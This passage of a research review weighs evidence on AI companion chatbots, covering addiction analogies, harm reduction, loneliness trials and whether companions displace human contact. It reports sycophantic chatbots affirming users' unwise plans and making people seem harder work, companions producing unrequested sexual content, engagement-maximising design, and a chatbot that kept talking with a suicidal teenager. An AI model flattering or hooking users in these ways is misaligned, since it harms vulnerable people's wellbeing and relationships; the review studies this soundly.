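Questionnaires may also miss people who think they have a problem. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 considered themselves dependent, but existing scales did not classify them as such. They mostly meant that they used chatbots constantly, handed tasks over to them and felt their own abilities fading. They typically answered 2 on a five-point scale when asked whether they used chatbots to manage their feelings. Figures for "AI dependence" may therefore reveal little about companionship.

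Distress after losing an AI companion is weak evidence of addiction. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users reported grief and anger, which Vasiliu likens to withdrawal. But people also grieve when a close friend moves abroad, which isn't a sign of addiction. Failed attempts to cut down, or losing a job because of nights spent chatting, would be better evidence.

Harm reduction doesn't require knowing whether users of AI companions are addicted, just as needle-exchange staff don't need to know whether a client meets the criteria for addiction before handing over a clean syringe. The case for restricting use depends more on the answer, because overriding an adult's choice is easier to defend if that adult has lost control of it.

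### Harm, need and relief

Companies could remove some of the harm from AI companions without anyone using them less, just as clean needles reduce infections without requiring anyone to take fewer drugs. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) found that the most widespread harm users reported was sexual, violent or otherwise distressing content they had not asked for. One participant deleted a companion after a few weeks because it began expressing a sexual fetish unprompted. The next most widespread harm came from the safety mechanisms themselves, so careless safeguards can make things worse.

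Other harms come from the time people spend with a companion. A man who talks to his companion instead of sleeping or seeing his brother loses that sleep or time together, however good the content is. The most frequent concern among users in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* was the addictive quality of long-term use, and a content filter would do little about that.

Heroin is a poor comparison for the need behind AI companion use. Kumari and Otermans suggest that reliance on chatbots may reflect unmet social needs rather than something wrong with the individual. Gill's comparison to a painkiller fits better, since relief from real pain is worth having even when the cause is untreated, and taking the painkiller away doesn't remove the pain.

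Vasiliu describes a case in which treatment took a middle course. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression had used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers, all modelled on his idol. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two figures who resembled caring sisters and to leave out love themes. He improved over the next ten days. Like methadone, the replacement met some of the same need with less disruption. But one patient followed for ten days can't show that the change caused the improvement.

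### Why gambling may be the closer comparison

Psychiatric Times (2025) likens chatbot companies to a drug pusher handing out free samples in a schoolyard. The comparison fits the companies' motive but overlooks how much they know about their users. A heroin dealer rarely learns what happens after a sale, whereas an online gambling company can see each bet, the time of night and the run of losses, so a regulator can reasonably expect it to notice a customer in trouble. A companion company also has a record of what users have said about their feelings.

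AI companies can have a running record of what a user says in a crisis, which needle-exchange workers never had, and this makes inaction harder to excuse. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend* describes a lawsuit over the suicide of a 16-year-old. His parents allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged his messages about self-harm, but that ChatGPT never ended the conversations.

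Some companion products also use gambling techniques. *AI companions risk over regulation with state legislation* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank wary of such laws, discusses loot boxes, tokens and virtual rewards that exploit children's inability to see that a product is manipulating them into spending more money or time.

Competition also pushes companies to make their companions addictive. Bernstein argues that a company that makes its companion less addictive will lose users to rivals, and so wants a legal minimum that binds them all. The pressure probably depends on how the company earns its money. A flat monthly subscription brings in the same amount however long a user spends with the companion, whereas advertising can bring in more with every extra hour. Bernstein reports that companies are increasingly turning to advertising, which would make their incentives more like a casino's.

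AI companions resemble gambling less on the user's side than on the operator's. Vasiliu notes that gambling disorder centres on financial gain and chasing losses, while a chatbot's reward is immediate, personal conversation. Gambling is therefore a better guide to regulating the operator than to understanding why a lonely person keeps coming back.

Companies can change an AI companion overnight, and experience with heroin and gambling offers little guidance on this. For harm reduction it is a great advantage, because a safer version can reach every user on the same day, while health workers had to hand out naloxone in person. But a sudden change can also hurt users. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* describes a man named Mike, whose companion Anne disappeared when the Soulmate app closed in 2023. He said he felt he was losing the love of his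 life. A gambler whose favourite game disappears, by contrast, can usually find another much like it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which analyses Reddit accounts relevant to teenagers, also reports distress after changes to a companion's memory or availability, and recommends letting users transfer, pause or end the relationship themselves.

Bernstein's medical model is also harder to apply to companions because their behavior could change suddenly after approval, while a pill's formula stays the same. Regulators would have to keep checking them, and a recall could cause the kind of loss that Mike described.

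### When safer hours add up to more harm

The public-health formula for total harm also works for companions, with hours as the unit of use. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose people spend 1,000 hours with an AI companion and each hour does 1 unit of harm. A redesign cuts the harm to 0.6 units per hour, so total harm falls from 1,000 to 600 if use stays the same. If the safer product attracts more use, total harm still falls as long as use stays below about 1,667 hours (1,000 ÷ 0.6). At 1,500 hours, total harm is 900, but at 1,800 hours it is 1,080, which is more than before the redesign.

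So far every hour does harm, which may be roughly right for cigarettes. Now suppose that a share *s* of the hours belongs to people with no human alternative, who gain 0.9 units per hour, while everyone else still loses 0.6. The average effect of an hour is:

0.9*s* − 0.6(1 − *s*) = 1.5*s* − 0.6

This is positive when *s* is above 0.4. If half of 1,000 hours belong to people with no alternative, the companion does 150 units of net good. Halving everyone's hours would cut that to 75, while halving only the hours of people who have an alternative would raise it to 300.

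Growth in use can reverse the result. Suppose the redesigned companion attracts another 500 hours of use, all from people who would otherwise have seen friends. The isolated users still gain 450 units, but the others now lose 600, so the net effect is a loss of 150. The reversal comes from the change in the mix of users, not from any hour becoming more harmful.

Researchers don't know the value of any of these quantities. There is no common unit for comparing a calmer evening with a lost friendship. Harm per hour probably isn't constant, since a third hour at two in the morning may do more damage than a first hour after dinner. The share *s* refers to hours rather than users, so a survey to estimate it would have to count isolated users and also measure how long each of them talks. Nobody has measured how much a safer design would increase use, or who the new users would be.

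The gain of 0.9 is the most doubtful number. Kirk and colleagues found no lasting benefit from warmth in the general population, and they did not set out to test people with nobody else to talk to. If Gill is right about the vulnerability paradox, the calculation also separates people too neatly into those who benefit and those who are harmed, because the same isolated person may gain comfort from the first hour and lose sleep because of the third. Whether someone has a human alternative may not be fixed either. A companion that made a lonely man less likely to answer his sister's calls would raise *s* by making him more isolated, and the formula would count his extra hours as a benefit.

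## Do AI companions relieve loneliness?

People usually feel less lonely straight after talking to an AI companion, but most trials that ran for weeks found no lasting relief. In the largest of these, people who used a companion ended up lonelier than those who carried on as usual.

### Fifteen minutes, then a week

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested the short-term effect in a series of experiments. They got the idea from Replika's chief executive and her investors, who had told them the app made its users less lonely.

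*Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, by the blogger benmtappin, describes the shortest experiment, in which people rated their loneliness before and after 15 minutes of a randomly assigned activity. Loneliness fell by roughly the same amount among people who talked to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and people who talked to an anonymous stranger online. It did not fall among those who watched YouTube or sat with their thoughts. But a stranger online is a weak stand-in for human company in general, and no group in the experiment spent the time with a friend.

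In a longer experiment, which lasted a week, people who talked to GPT-4 reported less loneliness than the comparison group on most days. The abstract of the published paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (*Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026), describes the benefit as "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". Someone could feel this relief every day for a week and still be as lonely as before once the week ended.

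Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's account of the research, also reports that the loneliest participants gained the most. This is encouraging for designers of companions for isolated people, but these participants also had the most room to improve.

De Freitas and colleagues think the relief comes mainly from feeling heard, the sense that someone understands your thoughts and feelings and receives them with attention, empathy and respect. To test this, they compared a caring companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a bot that could do only basic tasks. The chatbot's conversational competence explained part of the relief, but feeling heard explained more. A further experiment indicated that distraction and talking about oneself could not account for the effect alone. That experiment also measured loneliness only once, after the conversation, and still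 found the benefit, which makes it less likely that people reported an improvement just because they had been asked the same question twice.

If companions relieve loneliness by making people feel heard, a designer who makes one colder to discourage use may also remove that relief. But these experiments measured how people felt over one week at most.

### Two weeks with a peer, a chatbot or a diary

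In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) gave each of 296 first-semester university students one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen first-year student they didn't know. Others texted "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a good friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. All three groups used the messaging app Discord and filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale before they began and again on day 15.

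In a trial where new students texted a person, used a chatbot or kept a journal, only those who texted a person became reliably less lonely. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that their loneliness fell by around 9%, compared with around 2% in each of the other groups. On the full UCLA scale, a 9% fall would take a student from 45 to about 41, and a 2% fall from 45 to about 44. The trial had no group that did nothing, so even the 2% may just reflect new students settling in.

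UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. This doesn't fit well with the theory that feeling heard is enough to relieve loneliness. If it were, Sam should have relieved loneliness more than an ordinary 18-year-old did.

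Li suspects that what's missing is the chance to give support in return. Students were more likely to return care when they were talking to a person, and Li thinks doing so makes people feel that they matter. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, because the researchers did not vary how much support students could give. A more mundane explanation is that the peer attended the same university and could become a real friend, whereas Sam could not.

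Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, cautions against applying the result to everyone. First-year students are at risk of loneliness, but they have many potential friends around them. She thinks companions could still be valuable to more isolated people, such as the elderly.

Another trial with students found that a chatbot reduced loneliness. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes 120 college students with severe loneliness, some of whom used Replika according to a detailed plan. They regularly told the chatbot how they felt, had deep conversations with it, completed psychological assessments and got help with their studies. This resembles guided self-help more than casual chat with a companion, so the plan may have helped as much as the software. Still, the trial is useful because most others include few severely lonely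 people.

### Three weeks of Replika

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared a commercial companion with an activity that has no social content. They recruited 183 American adults online and randomly assigned them to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants uploaded screenshots to prove they had done the task. The analysis covered the 155 who finished.

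Replika made no significant difference to loneliness on the full UCLA scale, or to social health, which includes belonging and satisfaction with friendships. But with about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of around 0.45 standard deviations or more. Replika could have helped or harmed people by half that amount without the researchers noticing.

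After a week, Replika users scored 1.95 on a five-point scale of wanting company, support or someone to talk to, compared with 1.46 among the word-game players. The gap was similar after two weeks and had gone by the end of the third. Because the scale asked whether people wanted or needed company "right now", the higher scores could mean either that Replika made people more interested in human contact or that the chats left them unsatisfied.

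Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also said it had done more good for their relationships, but there was no detectable link between how humanlike they found it and their scores on the social health questionnaire. User testimonials should therefore be treated with caution, since people can sincerely report that a companion improved their social life when a broader measure shows no sign of it.

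The trial gives little reason to fear that an ordinary adult will get hooked on a companion within a few weeks. In a follow-up survey four weeks after it ended, 22% of the responding Replika users said they had kept chatting, while 62% of the word-game players said they had kept playing. However, Guingrich and Graziano recruited people for a paid study, so their sample may have included few of the people most drawn to companions.

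### A month of conversation

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that is easy to misinterpret. The researchers had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or anything), for nine conditions in all. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

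None of the randomly assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Loneliness did not differ significantly between people assigned an engaging voice and those assigned text, or between those assigned personal conversations and those assigned impersonal ones.

The more alarming result is that people who chose to talk to ChatGPT for longer had worse outcomes on all four measures, whichever condition they were in. But Fang and colleagues assigned the voice and the topic, not the length of use, so people might have talked to ChatGPT more because they were miserable. Guingrich and Graziano also describe the links as small, with coefficients of no more than 0.06 in either direction.

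Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample during the month. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether loneliness would have fallen more, less or not at all without it.

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, included people who carried on as normal for comparison. They asked half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 adult participants, making it by far the largest of the trials.

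The people who talked to AI enjoyed the conversations, but compared with the others, they became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving a person slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody.

A trial of this size can detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, so a statistically clear effect may still be small. Guingrich and Graziano's result would also be compatible with a small effect, because their trial would almost certainly not have detected one.

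The main weakness is that the researchers asked people both to use AI and to dwell on personal matters every day. A third group that wrote about personal matters in a diary would have helped to separate the two effects. Kirk and colleagues' trial gives some reason to suspect that the topic contributed to the result, since personal conversations left people slightly worse off than political ones did.

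Few people choose to use AI this way. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day ChatGPT trial with the same three kinds of topic as Fang and colleagues'. Emotional support made up 43% of conversations when participants received personal prompts, but less than 10% when they could talk about anything. Fréget and colleagues asked their participants to confide daily, which is therefore probably much more than most would have done by choice. Their result is a strong warning against prescribing AI conversation to the general public, but weaker evidence about lonely people who choose it.

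### Three months to a year

Evidence about people who live alone is scarce. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study in which 34 people over 50 who lived alone each received an Amazon Echo and were meant to use it for at least half an hour a day. The Echo is a voice assistant, much simpler than a modern AI companion. Participants greeted it, played games, meditated and made calls. Over three months, their loneliness fell slightly, and it fell more among those whose Echo had a screen for video calls.

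One participant, a man in his sixties with mild cognitive impairment, used the device to call his niece, whom he hadn't seen for a long time. The researcher recalls that his face lit up. Some of the benefit in this study therefore came from calls with relatives, and a sample of 34 is too small to show how much.

Osmonbekov also mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. People often join such programmes at a low point and would have felt somewhat better later anyway, so the pilot is weaker evidence than a randomised trial a third of its size.

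*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, surveying them repeatedly to examine whether loneliness or AI use came first. Loneliness predicted later use of AI for companionship, and that use predicted later loneliness.

This fits a vicious circle in which lonely people turn to chatbots and the chatbots make them lonelier, but Folk and Dunn did not assign anyone to use a companion. A divorce could lead a woman to use a chatbot in March and leave her lonelier in July, after mutual friends have drifted away, even if the chatbot had no effect. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* is about right in saying that use "may" worsen loneliness over time. Folk and Dunn both worked on Li and colleagues' trial, so the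 two studies are not quite independent, although their methods have little in common.

Long studies also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with lower well-being among users of Character.AI, but only 439 of the original 1,182 completed the follow-up. If people whose lives had improved were less likely to complete it, the study would make companionship look worse for well-being than it is.

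### Can a companion prevent suicide?

Maples and colleagues (2024) ran an early survey of students who used Replika. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that 3% of them said the app had helped to stop them from killing themselves. This is the most striking claim in favour of companions, and supporters have good reason to take it seriously. If even a few of those students were right, the benefit to them outweighs a great deal of time wasted on the app.

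The survey can't show whether they were right, because none of them could know what they would have done without Replika. People who had quit the app or been made worse by it were also less likely to be in a survey of its users, and anyone who had died could not be in it. The same students were lonelier than average and felt well supported by Replika, but De Freitas and colleagues warn that selection may explain such findings.

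Later research has not settled the question. The loneliness trials were designed to measure other things, and suicide is so rare that a trial would need a huge number of participants to detect any effect on it. The nearest positive evidence comes from a different kind of product, a chatbot called Therabot that experts had tuned for mental health treatment. In a randomised trial that benmtappin describes, it improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders over four weeks. The comparison group was on a waiting list, and waiting for treatment may itself make people feel worse. Therabot's results also don't show that a companion without such tuning would have the same effects.

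The 3% still matters for design because some users will turn to a companion in a crisis. A time limit that cut them off mid-conversation could be dangerous, regardless of companions' average effect on loneliness.

### Why the answers differ

The trials disagree less than their headlines do, because they compared chatbots with different things.

| Trial | Length | Alternative to the chatbot | Loneliness with the chatbot, by comparison |
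|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | YouTube, or one's own thoughts | Lower |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | An anonymous stranger | About the same |
| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | One sentence a day in a journal | About the same |
| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | Texting a fellow student | Higher |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No clear difference |
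| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Higher |

Even within a single trial, how well a chatbot appears to relieve loneliness can depend on the comparison. In Li and colleagues' trial, chatbot users became about 2% less lonely than they had been. The journal writers improved just as much, so the chatbot probably helped no more than writing a sentence a day would have. Loneliness fell about seven percentage points more among students who texted a peer.

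benmtappin argues that the right comparison is whatever the user would otherwise have been doing. That differs from person to person. For a man who would have watched television alone, the 15-minute experiment is a fair guide. For a student who would have gone down the corridor and knocked on a door, Li and colleagues' trial is closer. An average over both of them describes neither.

The trials also measured different kinds of loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues asked how people felt around the time of the conversation, whereas the UCLA scale measures how often people feel lonely. The widower could feel less lonely from nine until midnight every evening and still tick "often" beside "There is no one I can turn to" on Sunday, since his circumstances would not have changed. This may also explain why De Freitas and colleagues' chatbot did better than a journaling exercise, while Li and colleagues'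 did only as well as one. In both studies, people felt better after talking to the chatbot, but Li and colleagues also checked whether the improvement accumulated and found that it did not.

The results also depend on who takes part. Trials mostly pay people who had no particular wish for a companion and who may benefit less from one than devoted users do. Surveys of users have the opposite bias, because people who were disappointed have already stopped using their companions. A better design would recruit people who are about to start using a companion and ask a random half of them to wait.

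Chatbots have improved a great deal since GPT-3, and today's companions may do better. But even GPT-3 matched a stranger over 15 minutes, so poor conversation probably wasn't what prevented lasting relief. Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that people don't get the sense of being known by another person from a chatbot. If he is right, more fluent models will not help much. A companion that remembered years of someone's life would test his view better than any of these trials.

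### What each side can fairly claim

Supporters of harm reduction can claim that the comfort is real. Feeling less lonely for an evening benefits someone who would otherwise sit alone, even if the feeling is gone by morning. They can also point out that ten minutes a day with Replika did no measurable harm over three weeks. But they can't claim that companions treat loneliness, and a company that advertised its product as a cure would go well beyond the evidence. Fréget and colleagues' result should also worry them, because many companions invite users to confide daily, as the study's participants did. De Freitas and colleagues note that a companion may start a conversation by asking how the user is feeling. A harm-reduction designer would want to know whether being asked this every evening helps people.

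The longer studies give more support to discouragement. In the only trial that offered people a human alternative for two weeks, the human relieved loneliness more than AI did. The largest trial and the year-long survey both point to more loneliness with AI use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports that people who gave up AI of every kind for two weeks became less lonely than a control group.

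But Li and colleagues found each lonely student a partner, set up the chat and asked both of them to write every day. A companion that tells the widower to ring somebody does none of this. The trial therefore supports supplying human contact, which is a stronger and more expensive form of redirection than encouraging someone to seek it.

Providing human contact would take money, but it need not take much time. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme in which trained callers rang people two to five times a week for about ten minutes, and loneliness fell. Nobody has yet randomly assigned a large group of isolated adults to calls like these, an AI companion or neither, and followed them for a year.

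## Do AI companions displace human contact, and for whom?

An AI companion could make someone lonelier, even if none of their conversations go badly, by replacing conversations with people. It could do this by taking up time the user would have spent with others, changing whom they want to turn to when something goes wrong, or making friends and family seem like hard work by comparison.

An AI companion may reduce a person's human contact over time even if it displaces none at first. A woman who chats to a companion on an empty train loses no human contact that day, but if she comes to prefer its answers, she may ring her sister less often a year later.

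### Time that would have gone to people

Hours of use are a poor guide to lost human contact, which depends on how many of those hours the user would otherwise have spent with people. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the widower uses his companion for 21 hours a week and would otherwise have spent 2% of that time with people. He loses about 25 minutes of company a week. A student who uses a companion for only three and a half hours a week, but would have spent 30% of that time with friends, loses just over an hour.

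The student has lost more company, but the widower may miss his more. If he would otherwise have had an hour and a half of company a week, he has lost more than a quarter of it. If the student would have had 30 hours, she has lost less than 4%.

Nobody has measured these shares for companion users. The best experiment on displacement, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied ordinary ChatGPT users. It paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants, about half of them for 14 days and the rest, the control group, for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The control group gave up AI for one day, rather than none, partly so that both groups would feel they were taking part in the same kind of study.

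Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (β = −0.10). That is one point on the full UCLA scale if scores have a standard deviation of ten points. The two-week group also saw people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt better supported. In daily reports, the gap between the groups in how many people they interacted with widened over the two weeks. The two-week group worked about as much as the control group. There was no detectable effect on mood or general psychological well-being.

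Their written comments suggest how this happened. Some people asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. About 8% of the comments mentioned turning to people for this kind of help, 19% described seeking more interaction, and 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. But 42% reported little or no change.

Lost time is only part of the explanation, because the heaviest daily users did not gain the most from stopping. People with the oldest accounts gained more, perhaps because they had lost the habit of asking anyone else.

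Two weeks after the experiment ended, 442 participants answered another survey. The two-week group was still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. It also reported using AI less, although the usage records that 326 participants shared showed no clear difference.

Payment and dropout are reasons for caution. People in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 in the control group. In the two-week group, 86% finished the experiment, compared with 74% of the controls. If the controls who left were less lonely than those who stayed, the benefit of giving up AI would look larger than it was. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for dropout and got similar results, but reweighting can correct only for differences they measured.

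The more serious limit on what the experiment shows about companions is its sample. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, a fifth had never used AI socially, and about 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Every participant was also willing to stop for $40 a week, an offer that someone devoted to a companion might well refuse. The experiment shows that AI can displace human contact even when nobody is looking for company, but not what would happen if the widower lost his companion. He would also lose its comfort, and he may have no colleagues to turn to instead.

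### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* studied more relevant people but had a weaker design. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

But the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, when they also measured chatbot use and well-being, so they can't tell whether anyone's contact fell during the year. A man who started using a chatbot after his friends moved away would give the same answers as a man who had replaced his friends with one.

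The links are also small. Users one standard deviation above average in intensity of chatbot use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. One standard deviation less time with people went with about 0.14 less well-being. Multiplying the two gives 0.02, the part of the link between chatbot use and well-being that lower human contact accounts for. According to the abstract, lower contact "mainly explained" the link, but about 0.06, the larger part of the estimate, remained after the researchers controlled for contact. That remainder was not statistically significant.

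The users who returned were also not typical, because those with higher initial well-being and those who used the companions most intensively were less likely to come back. The researchers adjusted for this as far as they could.

Another approach is to ask users whether a companion has reduced their contact with other people. Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, asked 843 companion users aged 18 to 29 questions such as whether they now chatted with AI during time they used to spend with friends or family. The displacement they reported accounted for about a third of the link between companion use and loneliness.

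However, reported displacement correlated only weakly with how often respondents saw friends or family (−0.19), so each explains less than 4% of the variation in the other. Some respondents may have blamed the chatbot for a lack of social contact that had other causes. Others may have replaced one friend's company with AI and still seen plenty of people. Xiao treats the results as preliminary because the questions asked people to attribute their lost contact to AI and Xiao had not validated them on an independent sample.

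### A changed preference about whom to turn to

People often find comfort in a chatbot they went to for another reason. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, give the example of a worker who asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a coworker. If the reply is kind and useful, the worker may go to the chatbot first next time. The paper calls this path dependence, meaning that an earlier choice makes the same choice more likely later.

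Their main evidence comes from the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, which randomly assigned people to different topics. At the start and end, participants reported whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Among those who discussed personal matters every day, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, the fall was 5.4% and the rise 9.5%. Preferences barely changed among those who kept to impersonal topics.

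Because the topics were assigned at random, the difference between the groups probably reflects what people talked about rather than who likes to confide in a machine. Nobody had instructed the chatbot to provide emotional support, which suggests that a general assistant can shift people's preferences about as easily as they can start talking to it about their problems.

Such a shift is not yet displacement, since the assigned topic had no significant effect in the same trial on how much time people spent with others. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that what people say they prefer may not match what they do. A new preference might also take longer than a month to affect behavior, because it matters only when something happens that the person wants to talk about, and many people go a month without that.

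Over a longer period, some users seem to drift toward companionship. In *Living with AI Companions*, 331 people were still using chatbots after a year. Of these, 173 described the relationship in terms of companionship in the first survey and 217 did in the second. This fits what Shi and colleagues describe, but people who stay with a product for a year are likely to be those who have grown fond of it.

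### When people start to seem like hard work

Unlike friends, who interrupt, disagree and have problems of their own, a sycophantic chatbot keeps affirming the user's views. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to such a chatbot changes how users see the people in their lives.

In one experiment, 592 people each named someone they would normally ask for advice about a personal situation. They then discussed the situation with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected it to take more effort to make their chosen person understand. The effect was small (d = 0.18). A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would expect more effort than one from the neutral group about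 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). This may be the more worrying result, because someone who feels finished with a subject has less reason to raise it with a friend. But the experiment recorded only what people expected, not whether they later had the conversation. Both effects were larger when the person they had named was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

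A longer experiment divided 1,364 Americans among a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one and no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. During that time, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). They also came closer to treating the chatbot as equal to friends and family for advice. But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

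Satisfaction seems to have fallen because people compared the humans in their lives with the chatbot. The neutral group felt better understood by humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13. The sycophantic group did not feel significantly less understood by the people around them than the neutral group did. The gap was narrower mainly because they felt better understood by the chatbot, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

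The effects in these experiments may be larger than in ordinary use. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because flattery would make the most difference there. But the effects could also be smaller than in ordinary use, because the chatbot forgot each conversation, whereas many companions remember them, and the study lasted only three weeks.

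The main comparison was with a neutral chatbot, so the results are more about flattery than about chatbots in general. A harm-reduction designer could therefore make a companion less flattering without limiting how long people use it. Limiting time with a flattering companion would still expose users to the same flattery whenever they came back. But people like flattery. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best and was easy to talk to.

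A companion might also weaken the desire for human company. *Against frictionless AI* compares loneliness to hunger, as an unpleasant signal that gets people to message an old friend or accept an invitation they would normally decline. On this view, a companion that relieves loneliness may also remove the motivation to seek people out. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports a similar idea from Yutong Zhang, who calls AI companionship a "social snack".

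The little evidence there is doesn't clearly support the theory that AI companions dull the desire for company as a snack dulls hunger. Guingrich and Graziano's Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players did for the first two weeks, when the theory predicts they would want it less. The theory also assumes that lonely people can do something about their loneliness, but those with no one to message may just go on hurting.

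### Do isolated people lose more?

Someone who never has visitors can't lose visits to a chatbot. If AI companions reduce isolated people's human contact, they will mostly displace contact that might have come later, such as a friendship at a club the person never joined. This loss is harder to detect than a cancelled dinner, and a study of two or three weeks would probably miss it.

The experiments so far don't show that poorly connected people are more susceptible. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of sycophancy were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties. But their participants were a cross-section of American adults, few of whom are likely to have had no social ties at all.

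The best-known claim that isolated users fare worse comes from a different study of Character.AI. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the app. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. Those who gave that reason, about 12% of the sample, had lower well-being than the rest. The difference was greater among those who used chatbots intensively or disclosed more to them, but not when the researchers identified companionship from users' own descriptions of the relationship.

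In the paper's main results, more intensive use went with higher well-being overall, and the link was stronger for people with small social networks. Calculated from the published coefficients, the link is 0.36 for a user whose network is one standard deviation below average and 0.14 for a user one standard deviation above. These results do not support the report by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that intense use among people with smaller networks went with poor well-being.

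This result is not good evidence that heavy use helps isolated people. The intensity scale measures emotional connection to chatbots as well as time spent with them, so it partly measures enthusiasm, and cheerful people may be more enthusiastic about most things. Zhang and colleagues instead interpret the result as a sign that friends and family add less to well-being among heavy chatbot users, and the numbers are consistent with either interpretation.

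The study also tested whether the link between companionship use and well-being differed for people with small social networks, and found no meaningful difference (β = 0.07, p = 0.51). People with few close ties had lower well-being, and so did people who used chatbots for companionship. For people in both groups, well-being was about as low as one would expect from adding the two differences together. The study therefore provides no sign that companions make up for a lack of friends or especially harm people who have few.

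Three of the six questions in its measure of well-being concern loneliness, social support and belonging, so people with few close ties would tend to score lower whatever they did with chatbots.

### The people who seem to gain

Other surveys suggest that AI companions help isolated people most. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. In the previous three months, 168 had used AI for company, to share everyday experiences, to express feelings or to get reassurance.

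Among people with an average level of social connection, the users were 1.2 points less lonely than the non-users on the 3-to-9 version of the UCLA scale, after adjusting for age, education, health, living alone, recent bereavement and other circumstances. The gap was 1.6 points among people whose networks were at the lower quartile of the sample and 0.7 points among those at the upper quartile. Liu and colleagues cite a large study of Japanese adults that found a similar pattern. Companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people.

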